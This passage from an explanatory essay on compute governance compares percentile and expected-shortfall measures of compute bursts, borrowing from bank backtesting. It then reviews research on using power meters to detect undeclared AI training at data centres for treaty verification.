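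- if x is above v, the penalty is 0.95 × (x − v);
- if x is at or below v, the penalty is 0.05 × (v − x).

Suppose 4 percent of outcomes are 10 and the rest are 1. A forecast of 1 has an average penalty of 0.34 and a forecast of 10 has one of 0.43, so the better forecast is 1, which is also the 95th percentile. If 6 percent of outcomes are 10, the penalties are 0.51 and 0.42, so the better forecast is 10, which is again the 95th percentile.

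No such scoring rule exists for ES alone, and *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) concludes that ES therefore cannot be backtested this way. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) got around this in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* by scoring forecasts of VaR and ES as a pair. They also point out that elicitability matters for comparing two models, but not for testing whether a single model is correct.

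They then simulated 250 trading days 10,000 times. When the bank's model used better information than the regulator's standard method, tests of VaR and of ES both put it in the green zone about nine times in ten. When the standard method was better, the traditional tests of both VaR and ES still accepted the bank's cruder model. Only a direct comparison between the two models revealed the difference. The choice of test therefore mattered more than the choice between VaR and ES.

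Regulators may still lack the data for such tests. *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* (2018) notes that most proposed tests examine a related quantity instead of ES and need information that banks do not have to report. The Basel Committee dealt with this by basing capital on ES while still checking the models by counting VaR exceptions. That count still ignores how far a loss exceeds VaR, so a loss just above VaR and a ruinous one each count as a single exception.

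Most of this difficulty disappears for compute, because the report would describe what the chips did rather than forecast what they might do. Anyone with the complete log can calculate ES exactly. The difficulty returns if an auditor can check only a sample. In 200 randomly chosen intervals, about ten should be above the reported P95, and finding 25 would be strong evidence that the figure was too low. To check ES, the auditor would have to estimate an average from those ten or so high readings, a much less precise check if usage varied widely during the burst.

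Under the bank rules, a day counts as an exception if the bank cannot produce its VaR or its profit and loss for that day. Whichever figure a regulator chose, a compute rule could likewise record every missing sample as if the cluster had run at full capacity, so that a developer would gain nothing by losing the readings from a burst.

### Sensitivity to a few bad readings

An average of the highest readings is also more sensitive to errors than a percentile is. If the true rate is always 1 but the meter records 1,000 once in a month, P95 stays at 1, the mean rises to 1.12 and ES rises to 3.3.

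The 2013 consultation argues that moving from VaR at 99 percent to ES at 97.5 percent often makes the result less sensitive to extreme outliers. This is plausible because the lower level uses more data. With 250 daily results, VaR at 99 percent is the third-worst loss, while ES at 97.5 percent averages roughly the worst six. But the argument depends on lowering the level as well as changing the measure, because at the same level one absurd reading can raise ES without limit while barely affecting the percentile.

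A better reply for compute is that a regulator can reject any reading above the installed capacity. If the capacity in the example is 10, a single error can raise ES from 1 to at most 1.02.

Real but harmless peaks are a bigger problem. DeepSeek's hypothetical one-day test on twice its usual 2,048 chips would have raised ES for a 30-day month to about 3,400 chips. The regulator would have had to ask why, and the developer would have had to show that it was only a test. Under the carriers' rule, the test would not have prompted any questions, but neither would a training run of the same size.

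### What expected shortfall still misses

ES does not show how long a burst lasted. In the table of bursts, 18 hours at 19, 36 hours at 10 and 72 hours at 10 all have an ES of 10, and so would a whole month at 10. Bank rules account for time separately, by scaling up ES according to the assumed time a bank needs to get out of each type of investment, which ranges from 10 to 120 days.

A compute regulator could get some of the same information by asking for averages over several shares of the month:

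| Burst | Top 1 percent | Top 5 percent | Top 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 hours at 19 | 19 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 36 hours at 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 72 hours at 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.6 |

Together, the three averages distinguish the three bursts, but they don't show when a burst happened or whether it was one block or many scattered pieces.

ES also does not show what the work was for. A month with 36 hours of pretraining has the same ES as a month with 36 hours of weather simulation at the same rate.

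ES also leaves out everything below the top 5 percent. If a few days of work on 2,048 chips had fallen in the same month as R1's training on 512, ES would have excluded the reasoning stage, as P95 does.

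## Power meters that look for training second by second

Expected shortfall includes the readings that a percentile discards, but it is still calculated from five-minute averages, which hide any change lasting only a second or two. This hardly matters for measuring a 36-hour burst, but it matters more for telling what the chips were doing. Training makes a data centre's power draw rise and fall about once a second, and in 2026 researchers tested whether an outsider could detect training from that rhythm.

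### Why training has a rhythm

In each step of training, every chip processes its share of a batch of data. The chips then exchange their results and update the model together, and none of them can start the next step until the exchange is finished. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) reports that a chip can draw close to its maximum power while it computes and close to its idle power while it communicates. Because all the chips do this at the same time, the power draw of the whole site rises and falls with them. In the paper's data from a large training job, the variation was concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. The swings can reach tens of megawatts at a single data centre.

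The power use of other computing jobs also varies, but not in step. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* that the ups and downs of many independent tasks tend to average out. Suppose that 100,000 chips each vary by 200 watts. If they move together, the total varies by 20 megawatts. If they move independently, it typically varies by about 200 × √100,000 watts, or 0.06 megawatts. Carriers rely on the same effect when they don't charge customers for their peaks. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) predicts smaller swings from inference than from training, because fewer servers may work in step.

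Grid engineers have already seen rhythms of this kind. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a 100-megawatt data centre served by the utility Dominion Energy. In July 2025, after a nearby power line went out of service, engineers noticed swings of 10 to 15 megawatts and at first suspected that the grid was unstable. Records from earlier that day showed that the data centre's load was already cycling 0.4 times a second, and the outage had only concentrated the swings on one line. Over about a year, the load also cycled at 0.7 and, most often, 0.2 times a second, keeping each pattern for days. The study does not establish that the load was AI training.

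### What a five-minute average removes

Suppose a training site completes one step per second. It draws 100 megawatts for the first 0.7 seconds, while the chips compute, and 70 megawatts for the other 0.3 seconds. Its average power over one step is

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 = 91 megawatts.

Five minutes contain 300 steps, so the five-minute average is also 91 megawatts. A site that drew a steady 91 megawatts would produce the same reading. If the steps did not fit exactly into the five minutes, the leftover part of a step would shift the average by at most 0.02 megawatts, less than a thousandth of the 30-megawatt swing.

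More generally, if power oscillates smoothly at f cycles per second, averaging over τ seconds leaves this fraction of the swing:

|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

At 0.9 cycles per second, the results are:

| Averaging time | Share of the swing left |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 99 percent |
| 0.5 seconds | 70 percent |
| 1 second | 11 percent |
| 5 minutes | About 0.1 percent at most |

The meter must also read often enough. If it takes one instantaneous reading per second at a site that completes one step per second, it measures every step at the same point and records a flat line.

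The total energy survives the averaging, so a meter can be accurate enough for billing and useless for detecting training.

### Why utilities charge for the peak

Electricity utilities also bill on averages, but they usually charge for the peak that network carriers disregard. A large customer typically pays for the energy it uses, plus a demand charge based on its highest average power in any interval of the month, usually 15 minutes long.

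Suppose a customer draws 100 megawatts all month, except for one 15-minute interval at 150. At an illustrative $15 per kilowatt, that interval raises its demand charge from $1.5 million to $2.25 million, but its energy use by only 0.02 percent. Billing at the 95th percentile would exclude that interval and up to 143 more like it.

Utilities, like carriers, have to build for their busiest times. But an overload does more harm on a grid than on a network, as Woods pointed out in the dispute over carrier billing. Supply has to match demand at every moment, and if it falls short, the utility may have to cut customers off. The utility may also have to build a line and substation mainly for one large customer and size them for that customer's peak. Transformers and cables take minutes to heat up, so a 15-minute average is a reasonable measure of the strain on them.

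Some tariffs instead charge for the power a customer draws when the whole system is at its peak, much as billing by the provision ratio would for network traffic. According to Choukse and colleagues, utilities also compare large customers' planned and actual power use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes and may penalize large differences.

None of these averages would show the rhythm of training, which can cause problems if it matches a frequency at which the grid or a generator naturally oscillates. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) describes a 2019 incident in which a steam turbine in Florida caused a 200-megawatt oscillation that lasted 18 minutes and reached New England at 50 megawatts.

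Some utilities therefore set separate limits on fast swings. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) gives the example of Southern Company, which allows a large site at most 10 megawatts of variation at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second, and 2.5 megawatts between 5 and 55. To enforce these limits, a utility needs a meter fast enough to record the power swings that training produces.

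### Finding training in a site's power

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a power meter outside the operator's control could detect a training run at a site that had declared only inference. Treaties that ban or license large training runs would need this kind of check.

The researchers had no measurements from a large site, so they simulated the power use. They adapted their model of training from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025). In the model, power drops by about 30 percent while the chips communicate. One large training run made up 90 percent of the simulated AI load, and several smaller training and fine-tuning jobs made up the rest. For comparison, they replaced the large run with inference.

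Their detector splits five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strong each frequency is in each piece. It then looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one piece to the next. It must allow some change because a real run speeds up and slows down, for example when a chip overheats and the others have to wait for it. Engineers first developed this kind of tracking for sonar.

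A simpler test that looked for one fixed frequency found 98 percent of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23 percent when the rhythm wandered by a typical 0.4 cycles per second. The tracking detector found at least 96 percent of undisguised runs at every amount of wandering tested. The researchers set it to raise a false alarm in 1 percent of five-minute windows without a large training run.

To work this well, the detector needed a meter that read at least twice a second and averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, it found only 33 percent of the runs. With a one-second average, it found 32 percent, even though the meter was taking 20 readings a second.

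At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, an honest site would set off about 86 false alarms in a 30-day month, so a verifier would have to wait for a pattern before acting. This should be easy for a long run. In 36 hours, an honest site would set off about four false alarms, while an undisguised training run should set off more than 400 alarms. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a rule that combines the windows and keeps the chance of a false alarm over a whole day at around 0.1 percent.

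The main weakness of these results is that they come from simulated traces. Published measurements give the training model some support, but the researchers built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against a real site. If real inference has a more regular rhythm than they assumed, the method will produce more false alarms.

Real training may also have a wider range of rhythms than the detector covers. The detector searches between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, but Choukse and colleagues report cycles that last from less than a second to tens of seconds. The most common rhythm at Dominion's site, 0.2 cycles per second, is also below the detector's range, although faster overtones of a slow rhythm could still fall inside it. The detector can search lower frequencies if it is given longer pieces of data.

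The steps of a very short training run might come too fast for the detector. At the batch size that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume, Colossus 2 would need about 26 steps a second to fit its largest possible run into 36 hours. Larger batches would mean fewer steps, but detecting the runs that a monthly P95 leaves out would probably still require a much faster meter. The grid's existing recorders may not be good enough. Chatterjee and colleagues found that the usual type, which reports 30 or 60 times a second, can understate oscillations at such frequencies, and they recommend recording the electrical waveform as well.

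The detector looks for a rhythm in power use, and large batches of inference, some scientific software or a chip's own power controls can produce a similar one. Deliberately disguising training lowers the detection rate, but monitoring for longer recovers much of the loss. Data centre operators are also working to smooth out the power swings that the detector relies on, to meet the needs of the grid. If they succeed, the verifier will have to put its meter closer to the chips.

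If a developer splits one training run across several sites, the rhythm of power use could help link the sites. According to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), every participating site follows the same cycle. Separate percentiles for each site would not reveal this shared cycle.

### An alarm within seconds

A month later, Kimpson (2026) reported an experiment on real hardware in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He clamped a sensor around a power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. The chip trained and ran a language model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.

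This detector does not need examples of forbidden work. Kimpson first recorded the current while the hardware did what the operator had declared, which was reading prompts, generating text and idling. Software learned the patterns in those recordings and then flagged any five-second window that looked different. A new window began every second, and an alarm started when the software had flagged three of the last five windows.

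On the test day, the chip ran short episodes of training during declared inference. Kimpson excluded four that the recording had cut short, and the monitor detected the other 188. These lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, all shorter than the carriers' five-minute samples. The median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began while an earlier alarm was still on. Kimpson counted those 47 as detected.

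The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time and ran inference for only about 28 minutes. The monitor raised no false alarms during inference, but 28 minutes is too short to rule out a true rate as high as six an hour.

The method also depends on a clean recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for almost all of the chip's idle time. That would be a nuisance, but the verifier would notice it. If the recording is contaminated with training, the monitor can miss later training, and the verifier would see no alarms, just as if no training had taken place. Kimpson recommends that the verifier supervise the recording, spread it over several days, and occasionally test the monitor with work it should flag.

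A company that serves many models would have to record each type of work, and Kimpson did not test how well the method performs with many types. He also tested only one chip at a time, while frontier training uses many thousands.

An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something the operator had not declared. Scientific software also set it off, and so did a training run that discarded everything the model had learned. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but does not prove a violation.

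### Reports after the fact and live alarms

A billing meter summarises a period that has ended, and the carrier loses nothing by waiting until the end of the month because the customer can pay later. Detection has to happen during the period, while there is still time to respond.

A large training run on Colossus 2 could pass the EU threshold in about six hours, but a monthly report might not arrive until weeks later. A meter that checked every five minutes would have about 75 chances to detect the run before it passed the threshold.

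Errors also have different effects in the two kinds of meter. A small error in a billing meter causes a small error in the bill, which the carrier can correct. A detector either raises an alarm or does not, so an error means a false alarm about an honest developer or a missed training run. Someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept, and someone has to investigate each alarm. A three-second alarm is no more useful than a monthly report unless there is an agreed response to it.

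A detector cannot replace a report of total compute either, because it can show that training is probably under way but not how much computing the run has used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone set only a weak limit on the total, because the energy a chip needs per operation varies widely with the type of arithmetic. The limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can re-run the declared work and measure it.

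At two readings a second, live detection also collects about 5.2 million readings in a 30-day month, 600 times as many as a carrier does. These readings would reveal how long each training step takes, which a developer might prefer to keep secret. But the verifier could analyse them on site and send only the alarms to a central office. Chatterjee and colleagues describe grid-monitoring systems that similarly analyse readings at the substation and pass on only a summary.

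Power monitoring could detect a switch from inference to training that the compute figures might miss. When Colossus 2 makes that switch, the number of busy chips may not change, but the second-by-second pattern of its power draw probably does. Power monitoring would not help with short inference jobs like the search for the elliptic-curve seeds, because a site that had declared inference would be allowed to run them.
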